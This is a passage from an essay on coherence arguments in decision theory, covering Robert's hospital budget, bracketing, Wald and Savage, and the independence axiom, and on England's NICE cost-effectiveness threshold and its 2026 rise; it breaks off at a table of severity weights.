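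We can apply the test to Robert by treating the cost of saving a life as its price. In year 1 a child costs $250,000 and an old person $500,000, and in year 2 these prices swap. Robert saves four of each in both years. This combination costs $3 million in either year, so there is no strict preference and no violation. His choices fit a function equal to the smaller of the two numbers saved, plus a tiny bonus for every life so that it is strictly increasing. Afriat's formula can produce another, which scores each year's outcome as the smaller of c + 2o and 2c + o, where c is the number of children saved and o the number of old people. Four of each scores 12, and nothing that Robert could have afforded in either year scores more.

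Robert therefore passes Afriat's test while saving eight people from each group instead of 12. When economists say that his choices fit a consistent utility function, they mean that one function explains each year's choice from that year's options. In the hospital-budget argument, the function has to apply to the totals across both years, and Robert's total has to be the best he could have achieved with both years' money.

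An intermediate test lets money move between years but still values each year's lives separately. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines a record as additively rationalised if no other affordable way of distributing purchases across occasions gives a higher sum of utilities. Robert passes this test too if each year's utility is the number of children or the number of old people saved, whichever is smaller. Saving one more child and one more old person costs $750,000 in either year, so no way of dividing $6 million between the years can raise the sum above eight.

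| What the test compares | What utility depends on | Does the equal-numbers rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Each year's plan with other plans affordable that year | That year's outcome | Yes |
| Both years' plans with any others that cost $6 million in all | The sum of the yearly utilities | Yes |
| The two-year total with other attainable totals | The total saved in each group | No |

The test in the middle row is closely related to the price per life. According to Dziewulski and colleagues, Martin Browning found the condition for it in 1989, and Donald Brown and Caterina Calsamiglia showed in 2007 that the same condition identifies consumers who trade utility against money at a fixed rate. Weinstein and Zeckhauser found the same equivalence, with lives in place of utility, between an administrator with a fixed budget and one who puts a money value on lives.

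### Deciding one thing at a time

Psychologists and economists call it narrow bracketing when people make each decision as if it were the only one, and broad bracketing when they consider the combined result. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) bases its test for broad bracketing on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain if each concentrates on what it gives up least to produce. If two budgets have different price ratios, a broad bracketer must spend all of at least one budget on a single option. Robert's choices fail this test because he spends money on both groups in both years.

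This shortcut works only if costs are constant. If each extra child costs more to save than the last, both departments can fund both age groups without waste, provided that the cost of saving one more child relative to saving one more old person is the same in each department.

One of their experiments used imaginary apples and oranges. In one round, subjects had eight tokens to spend in a shop where apples cost two tokens and oranges one, and 24 tokens to spend in another shop where both cost two. Their pay depended on how many of each fruit they had in total, and a given number of pieces paid most when split equally between the two. Someone who does her best in each shop separately buys one apple and six oranges in the first and six of each in the second. She finishes with seven apples and 12 oranges, worth about $14.93. By spending all eight tokens in the first shop on oranges, she could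 have finished with ten of each, worth $16. She could also have finished with eight apples and 12 oranges, which is one more apple and just as many oranges as she got, and so is better whatever the two fruits are worth.

Very few subjects judged their decisions together. In experiments where they divided money between two investments or two strangers, 8 and 12 per cent respectively came within one small error of passing the test of extreme choices in both relevant rounds. The published version, *Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024), reports that 40 to 43 per cent of subjects across the three experiments were consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 per cent with broad bracketing. The subjects were students working on paper with no other aids, so hospital administrators with analysts and spreadsheets may do better, at least when the same person or office handles the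 decisions.

People can fail to consider decisions together even when the arithmetic is easy. Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, offered online workers extra pay for decoding 15 more sequences of letters. Some workers saw the total work and pay for each option. Others saw the extra work and pay, with the required 15 sequences and $2 payment listed separately on the same page. In one comparison, the first group wanted an average of $2.88 for the extra work and the second wanted $2.07, although the totals were identical and the second group could find them by adding 15 to 15 and $2 to the extra pay.

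Their paper also proves why weights are special. Suppose someone always reaches the same total whether she chooses separately or jointly, whatever options she faces. Given some continuity conditions and a good such as money in which to measure the rest, the value she places on two bundles together must equal the sum of their separate values. When there are several goods or periods, this makes her utility function linear, meaning a weighted sum. An administrator can expect two departments to achieve his goal separately if he gives them weights, but not if he cares about the smaller of two totals.

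### What a joint plan needs

The two-year comparison assumes that children saved in year 1 and year 2 count toward the same total. If Robert regards them as different goods, he has four goods instead of two, and saving four of each is Pareto-optimal. His plan fits weights of one for a child and two for an old person in year 1, and the reverse in year 2. By adding enough categories, he could defend any plan that is efficient within each year. The charge of waste therefore depends on his agreeing to count lives saved in different years together. Few administrators would say that children saved in different years are different kinds of goods, but annual targets can make them spend as if they were.

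Which weights fit the plan also depends on whether Robert can move money between the years. If each year's budget is fixed at $3 million, saving 12 children and 12 old people is consistent with valuing a child at anywhere from half an old person to two old people. If he can move money, he can save any mixture of 24 people, because saving a child costs $250,000 in year 1 and saving an old person costs $250,000 in year 2. The plan then fits only if a child and an old person count equally. If a child counted for one and a half old people, he should spend all $6 million in year 1 and save 24 children.

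Bargaining also causes less trouble here. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that when two parties have enough of some resource to pay each other for any change, the edge of their attainable set becomes flat. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions then both maximise the total surplus and split it equally. On Robert's flat edge, a stronger representative for the children could get more of them saved, but as long as the plan saved some of each group, a child's implied value would still equal that of one old person.

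Joint planning also takes some foresight. If each year's budget is fixed, Robert can avoid waste without a forecast by using the same positive weights every year, but he needs one to know what balance between children and old people those weights will produce. Suppose he counts everyone equally, expecting the two groups' costs to swap, but they stay as they were in year 1. He will save 24 children and no old people. The equal-numbers rule would have saved eight of each. That result is also Pareto-optimal here, because the rule wastes lives only when relative costs change. If he can carry money over between years, he needs a forecast even to avoid waste, because he has to judge whether a dollar will save more people now or later.

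Finally, somebody has to carry out the later part of the plan. Stiennon's reply to Dai assumes that people can commit in advance. Suppose Robert spends year 1's budget on children and promises year 2's to old people, but his successor goes back to saving equal numbers of each. The hospital will save 16 children and only four old people. If the old people's representative doubts the promise, she has good reason to insist that the hospital save four old people this year, even though both groups would do better if everyone kept to the joint plan.

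## What changes when outcomes are uncertain?

The nurse training on Robert's list is expected to save 100 lives. To get that figure, someone had to assign a probability to each possible result and take the weighted average. The training might be certain to save 100 people, or it might have an even chance of saving 200 or nobody. Robert's price per life is the same in both cases.

This does little harm when he funds many small projects whose results are independent. Suppose he has 1,000 projects, each with an even chance of saving two people or none. He saves 1,000 people on average, and 95 per cent of the time the total is between about 940 and 1,060, so his attitude to risk hardly matters. But an epidemic affects every ward at once, so the errors no longer cancel, and the hospital's experts may disagree about how likely a severe one is.

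### Probabilities as weights

Robert can still check an epidemic plan for waste without knowing how likely each outcome is. Suppose the coming epidemic will be either severe or mild, possibilities that decision theorists call states of the world. He has $10 million and three divisible projects, with the same numbers as in the example of the children and the old people. Surgery saves nobody in a severe epidemic because the operating theatres would have to close.

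| Project | Cost ($ millions) | Lives saved if severe | Lives saved if mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation beds | 10 | 40 | 0 |
| Routine surgery | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Extra nurses | 5 | 15 | 30 |

A plan is now dominated if another affordable plan saves more people in one state and no fewer in the other. The set of outcomes is still convex, so every plan that isn't dominated maximises the score for some pair of weights. Scaling both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which plan scores highest, so we can make them add up to one. We can then read the weights as probabilities and the score that Robert's plan maximises as an expected number of lives.

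| Probability of a severe epidemic | Best plan | Lives saved if severe | Lives saved if mild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 40% | Routine surgery | 0 | 80 |
| 40% to 67% | Extra nurses and half of the surgery | 15 | 70 |
| 67% to 86% | Extra nurses and half of the isolation beds | 35 | 30 |
| More than 86% | Isolation beds | 40 | 0 |

The critical-ratio rule also applies when outcomes are uncertain. If a severe epidemic has a probability of 75 per cent, the nurses save an average of 3.75 people per million dollars, while the isolation beds save 3 and surgery saves 2. Robert hires the nurses and puts the rest of the money into isolation beds, at a price of about $333,000 per expected life saved.

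A hospital can waste lives by acting on conflicting probabilities, just as Robert did by acting on conflicting values for children and old people. Giving up eight lives in a mild epidemic to save two more in a severe one makes sense only if a severe epidemic is at least 80 per cent likely. Giving up one life in a severe epidemic to save two in a mild one makes sense only if a severe epidemic is at most 67 per cent likely. No probability meets both conditions, so a hospital that makes both trades when it could make just part of a trade wastes lives.

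Averaging now follows from assuming only that Robert wants to save more people in either state and can fund part of a project. But the probabilities used in the average have to fit his plan and needn't match the evidence. Suppose his doctors are 99 per cent sure that the epidemic will be mild. Putting everything into isolation beds would then save 0.4 people on average, while surgery would save about 79. Yet no other plan dominates isolation beds, because none does as well in a severe epidemic. With enough far-fetched states on the list, hardly any plan is dominated. Even spending the whole budget on lucky horseshoes is undominated if the list includes a state in which horseshoes save more people than anything else.

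### A budget of false alarms

Statisticians had solved the same problem as Robert's decades before Weinstein and Zeckhauser pointed out the equivalence. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted the best way to decide between two hypotheses when a test can wrongly favor either one. Suppose a hospital uses a blood test to decide which patients to isolate.

| Test result | Share of infected patients | Share of uninfected patients | Ratio |
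|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 40% | 2% | 20 |
| High | 30% | 6% | 5 |
| Medium | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Low | 10% | 72% | 0.14 |

The hospital wants to isolate as many infected patients as it can, but no more than 5 per cent of the uninfected ones. Each test result now takes the place of a project. The share of infected patients with that result replaces the project's benefit, the share of uninfected patients with it replaces the cost, and the 5 per cent limit replaces the budget. The best plan starts with the result that has the highest ratio of the first share to the second. The hospital isolates everyone with a very high result, which uses 2 of the 5 percentage points, and then a randomly chosen half of those with a high result, which uses the other 3. Under this plan, it isolates 55 per cent of infected patients, and the critical ratio is 5.

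The hospital could get the same plan without a limit on false alarms, by deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Weinstein and Zeckhauser show that the critical ratio is then the product of two other ratios:

critical ratio = (probability of no infection ÷ probability of infection) × (loss from a false alarm ÷ loss from a missed infection).

The probabilities here are those before the test. If 10 per cent of patients are infected, the first ratio is 9, so a hospital with a cut-off of 5 treats a missed infection as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1 per cent are infected, the first ratio is 99, and a hospital with the same cut-off treats a missed infection as 19.8 times as bad. Somebody who sees only which test results lead to isolation can't tell these two hospitals apart.

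Robert's epidemic plan has the same ambiguity. If he saves 35 people in a severe epidemic and 30 in a mild one, he may think that a severe epidemic is 75 per cent likely and count every life equally. Or he may think that the two are equally likely and count a life in a severe epidemic as much as three in a mild one. We can infer his beliefs from his weights only if we already know his values.

Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule dominates it, which corresponds to what economists call an efficient plan. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, described statistics based on personal probabilities as a natural late development of Neyman and Pearson's ideas, though he acknowledged that this was controversial. Neyman and Pearson had fixed a limit on false alarms to avoid needing a prior probability, but every choice of limit implies some combination of a prior and a pair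 of losses.

### Wald's complete class theorem

Robert can often learn something before he spends. Suppose he holds back $1 million until the first week's case count arrives. Spending it on ventilators saves ten people in a severe epidemic and nobody in a mild one. Spending it on surgery does the reverse. He can also split the money between the two. The case count has an 80 per cent chance of being high in a severe epidemic and a 20 per cent chance in a mild one.

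| Rule | Average saved if severe | Average saved if mild |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy ventilators | 10 | 0 |
| Ventilators after a high count, surgery after a low one | 8 | 8 |
| Split the money equally after either count | 5 | 5 |
| Always pay for surgery | 0 | 10 |

Splitting equally after both counts saves three fewer lives on average than another rule would, whichever epidemic arrives. Considering each count separately doesn't reveal this loss, because any change to the split would save fewer people in one of the two epidemics. No prior probability justifies an equal split after both counts, either. An equal split makes sense after a given count only if the two epidemics are then equally likely. A high count multiplies the odds of a severe epidemic by four and a low count divides them by four, so the two can't be equally likely after both counts.

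The statistician Abraham Wald proved the general result in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (1947). A decision rule assigns an action, or a random choice between actions, to each possible observation. Its risk in a given state is its average loss in that state. A Bayes rule minimises the average risk across states, weighted by some prior. This amounts to updating the prior after each observation and choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. Wald showed that, under some weak conditions, for any decision rule there is a Bayes rule with no greater risk in any state.

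The simplest version of the complete class theorem requires finitely many states, observations and actions, and a decision-maker who can randomise. The attainable risks then form a closed, convex set. For each admissible rule, the separating-hyperplane argument that gave Robert his weights gives a prior under which that rule is Bayes. Every non-Bayes rule is dominated by some Bayes rule. With infinitely many states, the complete class may also have to include limits of Bayes rules, as Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* notes.

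Weights of zero are a problem here too. In *Complete Class*, Demski (2018) at first thought that every admissible rule is optimal for some prior that gives every state positive probability. A commenter gave the counterexample of a forecaster who predicts the probability of heads for a coin that always lands the same way, and whose loss is the squared error. Always predicting zero is admissible, because every other prediction does worse if the coin always lands tails, but it is optimal only for someone certain of tails. The counterexample works because the forecaster can choose any number between zero and one, which makes the edge of the attainable set curved. With finitely many actions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior with no zeros.

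In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky wants to show that anyone who avoids dominated strategies must behave as if multiplying utilities by probabilities. He calls Wald's theorem "the real argument" for this and admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. The theorem suits his purpose because its premise concerns waste. Von Neumann and Morgenstern start from axioms that don't concern waste, and they also take the probabilities as given.

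### What Wald's theorem assumes

Critics question how much the theorem proves beyond its assumptions. It takes as given a number for the loss from each action in each state. Robert can get these numbers by counting lives, but in other applications someone has to supply them. *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* (2026) objects that this assumes a utility function. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) objects that the theorem covers only agents who can already rank every pair of actions within each state, so it can't show that an agent must have such a ranking to avoid dominated strategies.

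It also assumes some probabilities, such as the 80 and 20 per cent in the case-count example. Demski finds this strange in an argument for using probabilities and suggests treating a misleading count as part of the state. Robert then has four states instead of two, because each kind of epidemic can come with a high or a low count.

The remedy works, but it weakens the argument. With four states, splitting the money equally saves five people in each. Following the count saves ten people in each of the two states where the count is accurate and nobody in the other two, so it no longer dominates the equal split. The equal split is now consistent with a prior on which the count carries no information. Robert could similarly defend equal numbers every year by treating children saved in different years as different goods.

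Randomising also brings in probabilities. Demski proposes to make the coin tosses part of the state and to build the numerical losses from a ranking of actions within each state, but he only sketches how this would work. Robert's first epidemic example avoids both problems because he can divide his projects and count lives. In that case, the argument produces probabilities from premises that contain none.

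### Savage's theorem

Leonard Savage had a more ambitious aim in his 1954 book. He started with only a person's preferences between acts, where an act specifies the outcome in each state. If these preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. Roughly, if Robert would rather bet on a severe epidemic than on drawing a red ball from an urn, with the same prize for either bet, he considers the severe epidemic more likely.

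Savage assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state. This lets him separate probability from value, which we can't do from the choice of a test. An administrator who cares more about saving lives in a severe epidemic would have to describe lives saved then as a different outcome.

Savage motivated two of his axioms with what he called the sure-thing principle. Baccelli and Hartmann, in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, explain that it was an informal idea about dominance and that he hardly returned to it once he had the axioms. One axiom requires that states in which two acts have the same result don't affect which act a person prefers. The other requires that a person's ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the state.

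Wald assumes that the decision-maker avoids dominated rules, whereas Savage starts from axioms that don't always rule out dominated acts. *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* (2026) gives a case with infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Each state has a probability of zero although together they have a probability of one, which Savage's axioms allow. Suppose one act gives 1/n more utility than another in state n, so that it is better in every state. The first thousand states have a combined probability of zero, and in all the others the gain is less than a thousandth, so the expected gain is less than a thousandth. The same reasoning shows that the expected gain is less than any positive number. It is therefore zero, and Savage's theory treats the two acts as equally good.

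*Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) reaches the same result in a similar way. Most mathematicians would avoid the problem by requiring the probabilities of separate states to add up even when there are infinitely many, but Savage didn't want to restrict his theory to events for which that is possible. The problem can't arise between acts with finitely many outcomes. If Robert counts whole lives in a population of limited size, everything he could do is an act of this kind.

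### Justifying several valuations at once

An auditor who wants to know whether Robert's decisions make sense together can ask him what each uncertain project is worth to him. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, work out when a single probability can justify all the answers. Suppose act a gives xₐ(s) in state s, and someone values it at cₐ for certain. There is a probability under which every act's expected value equals its valuation exactly when nobody can find multiples mₐ, positive or negative, such that in every state s

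m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … > m₁x₁(s) + m₂x₂(s) + …

One direction is easy to prove. If such a probability exists, the two sides have the same average, so the left side can't be larger in every state. The converse is a version of the fundamental theorem of finance, in which the valuations are prices and the multiples are amounts of each asset to buy or sell. Gilboa and Samuelson use the theorem to judge decision-makers instead of markets.

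Their main example is an investment fund manager who is unsure about the long-run effects of global warming. She can choose an act that pays 1 in the first of two possible states and 0 in the second, written (1, 0), its opposite, (0, 1), or a safe act, (0.4, 0.4). She chooses the safe one. No probability justifies this choice, because at least one of the other two acts always has an expected value of 0.5 or more. To expose the conflict, a sceptic can take one unit of the safe act and subtract half a unit of each of the others. If she values the safe act at 0.4 and the others at no more than that, the combination is worth at least zero by her valuations, but it pays −0.1 in both states.

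The manager might reply that she had no probability she could trust. Suppose she considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 possible for the first state and judges each act by its lowest expected value in that range. All three acts are then worth 0.4, so the safe act is as good as any. With a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the safe act would be strictly the best. Gilboa and Samuelson prove that some set of probabilities justifies a list of valuations in this way exactly when the sceptic has no winning combination with at most one negative multiple. His combination has two, so it no longer counts against her.

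Whether the manager is wasting anything depends on what else she can do. Her safe act is an unsupported plan, like the programme that saved four children and four old people. If she could put half her money into each of the risky acts, she would get 0.5 in both states. Tossing a coin to choose between them has the same effect if she judges each state by its average outcome. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, concludes that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility, even if she uses Wald's own cautious rule of minimising the greatest risk. Her preferences between acts may still not fit expected utility.

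Caution can still lead to fewer lives saved if Robert applies it one decision at a time. Suppose he uses the range from 0.3 to 0.7. One department offers him a choice between a risky programme that saves 100 people in a severe epidemic and nobody in a mild one, and a safe programme that saves 40 in either. He values the risky programme at 30 and takes the safe one. Another department offers him a similar choice, except that its risky programme saves 100 people in a mild epidemic and nobody in a severe one, and he again takes the safe one. He saves 80 people whichever epidemic arrives, but the two risky programmes together would have saved 100. This is the sceptic's objection about combinations of acts, and it is justified if Robert could have planned both decisions together.

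### The argument over independence

The independence axiom is the most contested assumption in expected utility theory. It requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise, whatever C is. Without this axiom or an equivalent, a person can rank gambles consistently without maximising the expected value of any utility function.

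Many people make choices that don't maximize expected utility. Yudkowsky adapts an example by the economist Maurice Allais, in which most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair of gambles is the first pair with every chance of winning halved. If $1 million is worth u, $5 million is worth v and winning nothing is worth zero, the first preference requires u to be greater than 0.9v and the second requires u to be less than 0.9v.

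To show that this is wasteful, Yudkowsky imagines a coin toss and a switch set to A. If the coin lands heads, you win nothing. If it lands tails, you get the certain million with the switch at A, or the 90 per cent chance of five million with the switch at B. Before the toss you face the second pair of gambles, so you pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, you face the first pair, so you pay another penny to move the switch back to A, and you are two pennies poorer with the switch where it started.

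*On The Independence Axiom*, a widely read LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that you can avoid this loss without accepting the axiom. It compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried to prove for two thousand years before they found that consistent geometries exist without it. The argument relies on a theorem from Hammond's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988), which represents a decision as a tree of choices, chance events and uncertain states. According to the theorem, people must satisfy independence if they always carry out their plans and, at each point, consider only what can still happen. The post keeps the first condition but lets people also consider what can no longer happen.

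The result is what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. A resolute person pays one penny to move the switch to B and then leaves it there, as planned. He has lost nothing that he wanted to keep. But after the coin lands tails, he holds a gamble he would reject if he were choosing afresh, and critics doubt that it is rational to follow a plan against one's present preferences. A person who expects to move the switch back could instead refuse to pay the first penny. The post originally presented this as another way to avoid exploitation, but it was revised after a commenter objected that people who plan around their own future choices can still end up paying for something they could have had for free.

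Commenters also criticised its main positive example, an investor who maximises the long-run growth rate of her wealth. When her bets multiply her wealth, this is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is an expected utility and therefore satisfies independence.

Other disputes are about what counts as an outcome. Suppose Robert has one liver and two patients with equal claims to it. He might prefer tossing a coin to giving it to either patient outright, but independence implies that the toss is no better if the two patients are equally good choices. Defenders of the axiom can reply that a fair procedure is part of the outcome. But if we may add anything to the description of an outcome, no behaviour could violate the axiom, and it would give Robert no guidance. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) uses this difficulty to challenge the arguments for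 independence. If people value features of a gamble for their own sake, as well as its possible results, we can't call their choices irrational just because they end up with less of everything else.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* appeared a month after the LessWrong post and defends the other side with a new theorem. In the theorem, a leader must appoint a successor before anyone knows which decision the successor will face. The first premise is that the leader's choices depend only on the gambles available. The second is that if some candidate would act as the leader would, the leader appoints that candidate or one who gives the same chances of each outcome. Such a leader must maximise expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties. The proof doesn't involve money or exploitation, which is an advantage over the story of the switch.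 But a resolute person would reject the first premise, because after the coin toss his choice depends on his earlier plan as well as on the gambles still available.

We couldn't tell from one decision whether Robert violates independence. If he takes the certain million, his choice fits a utility function on which $5 million is worth little more than $1 million. If he takes the 45 per cent chance in the other problem, his choice fits one on which $5 million is worth several times as much. He violates independence only if he would make both choices, so an observer has to compare what he does in the two problems, as Wei Dai did with bargaining.

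## Do health systems pay one price for health?

To check whether a real health system is consistent, we must compare decisions about treatments that do very different things. A hip replacement rarely saves a life, and a new cancer drug may add only a few months. Health economists usually compare them in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). They multiply each year of life by a number for its quality, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as death. Someone who lives ten years at a quality of 0.7 has seven QALYs, and an operation that raises the quality of those years to 0.9 adds two more. The quality numbers come from surveys in which people judge how good or bad various states of health would be.

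### From the critical ratio to the threshold

Milton Weinstein and Richard Zeckhauser described the critical ratio in 1973, and four years later Weinstein brought it into medicine in a paper with the physician William Stason. To find its critical ratio as Robert does, a health service would have to know what all its treatments cost and achieve, and no health service knows this. In many of them, an agency instead sets a cut-off in pounds or dollars per QALY, called a cost-effectiveness threshold, and tests each new treatment against it. The threshold stands in for all the treatments the agency hasn't examined, so it leads to good decisions only if it is close to the cost per QALY of what the health service gives up when it pays for something new.

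The best-known threshold belongs to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS). Its committees compare each new medicine with current care. If a drug costs £12,000 more per patient and adds half a QALY, its incremental ratio is £24,000 per QALY. When NICE recommends a medicine, the NHS must by law fund it, normally within three months.

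NICE began work in 1999 without an explicit threshold and adopted a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2004. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), the range reflected the committees' past decisions and was a pragmatic compromise between affordability and access. NICE had inferred a price from its own choices, as Yudkowsky's observer does with Robert, but unlike in Robert's case, nobody had shown that those choices made the best use of the budget.

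### What the NHS gives up

According to NICE's manual, the highest acceptable ratio should be the opportunity cost of whatever a new treatment displaces. Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* that the original range came from deliberation, partly because no estimates of that cost existed.

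In 2015 a team led by the health economist Karl Claxton published an estimate that the British government still relies on. Local NHS bodies spend different amounts on cancer, heart disease and other kinds of illness. The team used these differences to estimate how death rates change with spending, and converted the results into QALYs. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* recounts that they found an extra £10 million produced 773 QALYs, or £12,936 per QALY.

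Later estimates are mostly lower. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* lists one of £5,000 to £15,000 and another of £5,000 to £10,000, both for the decade from 2003. A core group of researchers produced all of these figures, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. A more recent study from the group uses data for 2016/17. Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, updated it with death rates for 2024/25 and estimated a cost of £153,000 per death averted, which is the closest NHS equivalent to Robert's price per life.

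These studies measure what an extra pound buys in the NHS as it is, not under the best plan, so their estimate isn't quite a shadow price. *Estimating health system opportunity costs* notes that they estimate an average relationship between spending and health. The NHS would lose fewer QALYs than the estimates imply if a manager who had to find savings cut something much less useful than average, and more if the manager cut something more useful. Under the best plan the choice would hardly matter, because every service would produce the same health from its last pound.

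The Department uses a rounded figure of £15,000 per QALY. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, objects in *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?* that this would be £19,085 in current prices. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues reject adjustments of this kind because inflation doesn't reflect which services the NHS now cuts or how much its patients need them. Both figures are below NICE's range.

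DHSC's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026), an official assessment of a change in drug pricing, also estimates what society would be willing to pay for a QALY, based on what people would pay to reduce their risk of death. So the government has at least four prices for a QALY.

| Figure | £ per QALY | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's standard threshold since April 2026 | 25,000 to 35,000 | What NICE will normally accept for a new medicine |
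| NICE's threshold for ultra-rare diseases | 100,000 to 300,000 | What NICE will accept for medicines with very few patients |
| The Department's marginal cost | 15,000 | What the NHS spends to produce one more QALY |
| The Department's social value | 70,000 | What people would pay for a QALY |

If the NHS spent its budget as Robert does, and counted every QALY equally, the first three rows would show the same number, though the last row could still differ. At these values, adding £15,000 to the NHS budget would buy something worth £70,000. This suggests that the budget is too small, but it doesn't show that the NHS wastes any of it.

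The Department's worked example uses both of its figures. A project costs the NHS £15 million and produces 1,200 QALYs. The same money would have produced 1,000 QALYs elsewhere, so the net gain is 200, worth £14 million at £70,000 each. An official who valued the 1,200 QALYs at £70,000 each and subtracted the £15 million would report a net benefit of £69 million. By that method, a £15 million project that produced only 300 QALYs would also look worthwhile, although other patients would lose 1,000.

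### Why the threshold rose in 2026

No government had changed NICE's standard threshold range in 26 years, and only NICE's board could change it. On 1 December 2025 ministers announced that both ends of the range would rise by £5,000. The increase was part of a trade deal in which the United States agreed not to impose tariffs on British medicines and medical devices for three years. Britain also promised to raise its spending on new medicines from 0.3 per cent of national income to at least 0.6 per cent in 2036. Ministers took the power to direct NICE in March 2026, and the new range came into force in April. It applies to medicines and other products that go through NICE's technology appraisals. NICE was still waiting to hear whether the government would extend it to the rest of its guidance.

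The government argued that the threshold should also serve aims beyond health, such as attracting drug companies, and that elected ministers should be accountable for it. It didn't argue that the NHS now gave up less health when it bought a drug. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues attribute the change to pressure from the US government and to companies' warnings that they would move investment elsewhere.

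NICE (2025) responded that in a tax-funded health service the government should decide how much to spend on health. The government should set the budget, but the budget then determines the price, so ministers can only choose whether the announced price matches it. Here the announced price went up and, according to Cross and colleagues, the NHS had to pay for the deal from budgets set six months earlier.

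### Who pays for a higher threshold

NICE accepts that every treatment it recommends takes money from care elsewhere in the health service. If the NHS buys a drug at £35,000 per QALY and would otherwise have produced QALYs at £15,000 each, it gives up about 2.3 QALYs for each one it gains. At £20,000 per QALY, the bottom of the old range, it gave up about 1.3 for each one gained.

If the Treasury gave the NHS an extra £35,000 to gain one more QALY from a new medicine, existing patients would lose no care. The drug still wouldn't be a good buy, because the same money could have produced 2.3 QALYs in ordinary services.

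The Department makes this calculation for its own policies. In 2026 it assessed a cut in the rebates that some drug companies pay to the NHS. The NHS would lose about £8 million over three years, which the Department converted into roughly 500 lost QALYs, worth £35 million. The companies' British shareholders would gain about £2 million. The Department went ahead to keep its two rebate schemes in line with each other and to honour the deal with the United States.

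In 2025 Huseyin Naci and colleagues applied the same reasoning to two decades of NICE's decisions. They estimated that the new medicines NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 added 3.75 million QALYs at an extra cost of £75 billion, or about £20,000 per QALY. The same money would have produced five million QALYs if spent on existing services, at £15,000 each. Although the patients who took the medicines gained, the population as a whole lost 1.25 million QALYs.

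Cross and colleagues applied it to the trade deal. They calculate that the deal will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036, and that about 229,000 more people will die if the NHS budget doesn't rise to match. They estimate 291,000 deaths when they include knock-on effects on social care.

A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the estimate counts the health the NHS gives up but not the health it buys, and that the price of a medicine often falls by more than 90 per cent when its patent expires, after which the NHS keeps the benefit at little cost. Both points are fair, so 229,000 is not an estimate of the net effect, but the net effect may still be a loss of health. If the £44.7 billion bought QALYs at £30,000 each, it would add about 1.5 million, compared with about three million from existing services at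 £15,000 each. If it mostly raises the price of medicines that the NHS would have bought anyway, it will add far fewer. NICE already recommends 91 per cent of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year, and expects the new threshold to add three to five more a year.

The reply also applies the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors in England and gets between 110,000 and 130,000 deaths, which it offers as a sign that something is wrong with the method. But the hospital-budget argument implies that pay rises, like other spending, lead to deaths elsewhere. The pay rises are still justified if keeping the doctors is worth more than what the NHS gives up. The result seems absurd only if we judge the policy by the deaths alone, without counting its benefits.

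The number of QALYs lost depends heavily on the estimate of marginal cost. Vallejo-Torres and colleagues cite a forecast that diverting £1 billion a year to new medicines would lose nearly 120,000 QALYs a year, which implies a marginal cost of about £8,300 per QALY. At the Department's estimate of £15,000, the loss would be about 67,000 QALYs a year.

On the other side, the early evidence comes from the industry. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports that patients' access to new medicines has improved, according to data from the trade body ABPI. The people who lose from displaced care are much harder to count, because nobody tells a patient that her scan is late to pay for someone else's drug.

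NICE has a partial safeguard for very expensive programmes, for which a threshold is unreliable. If a new product is likely to cost the NHS significantly more than £40 million in any of its first three years, NICE (2026) allows time to negotiate the price, and the NHS can ask to phase in the funding, normally over no more than three years. Phasing spreads out the displacement but doesn't change the threshold the product has to meet.

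### NICE's severity weights

Paying different prices for health isn't necessarily wasteful if a health system values some patients' health more than others'. In 2022 NICE adopted explicit weights that give more value to QALYs for people with severe conditions. It measures severity by how much health patients stand to lose under current care. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs they lose compared with people of the same age and sex without the condition. The proportional shortfall is that loss as a share of the QALYs they could expect without the condition. If the two measures give different weights, NICE applies the higher one. The cut-offs below come from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), and the last column shows the 2026 threshold multiplied by each weight.

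| Weight on each QALY | Proportional shortfall | Absolute shortfall | Threshold in effect (£ per QALY) |
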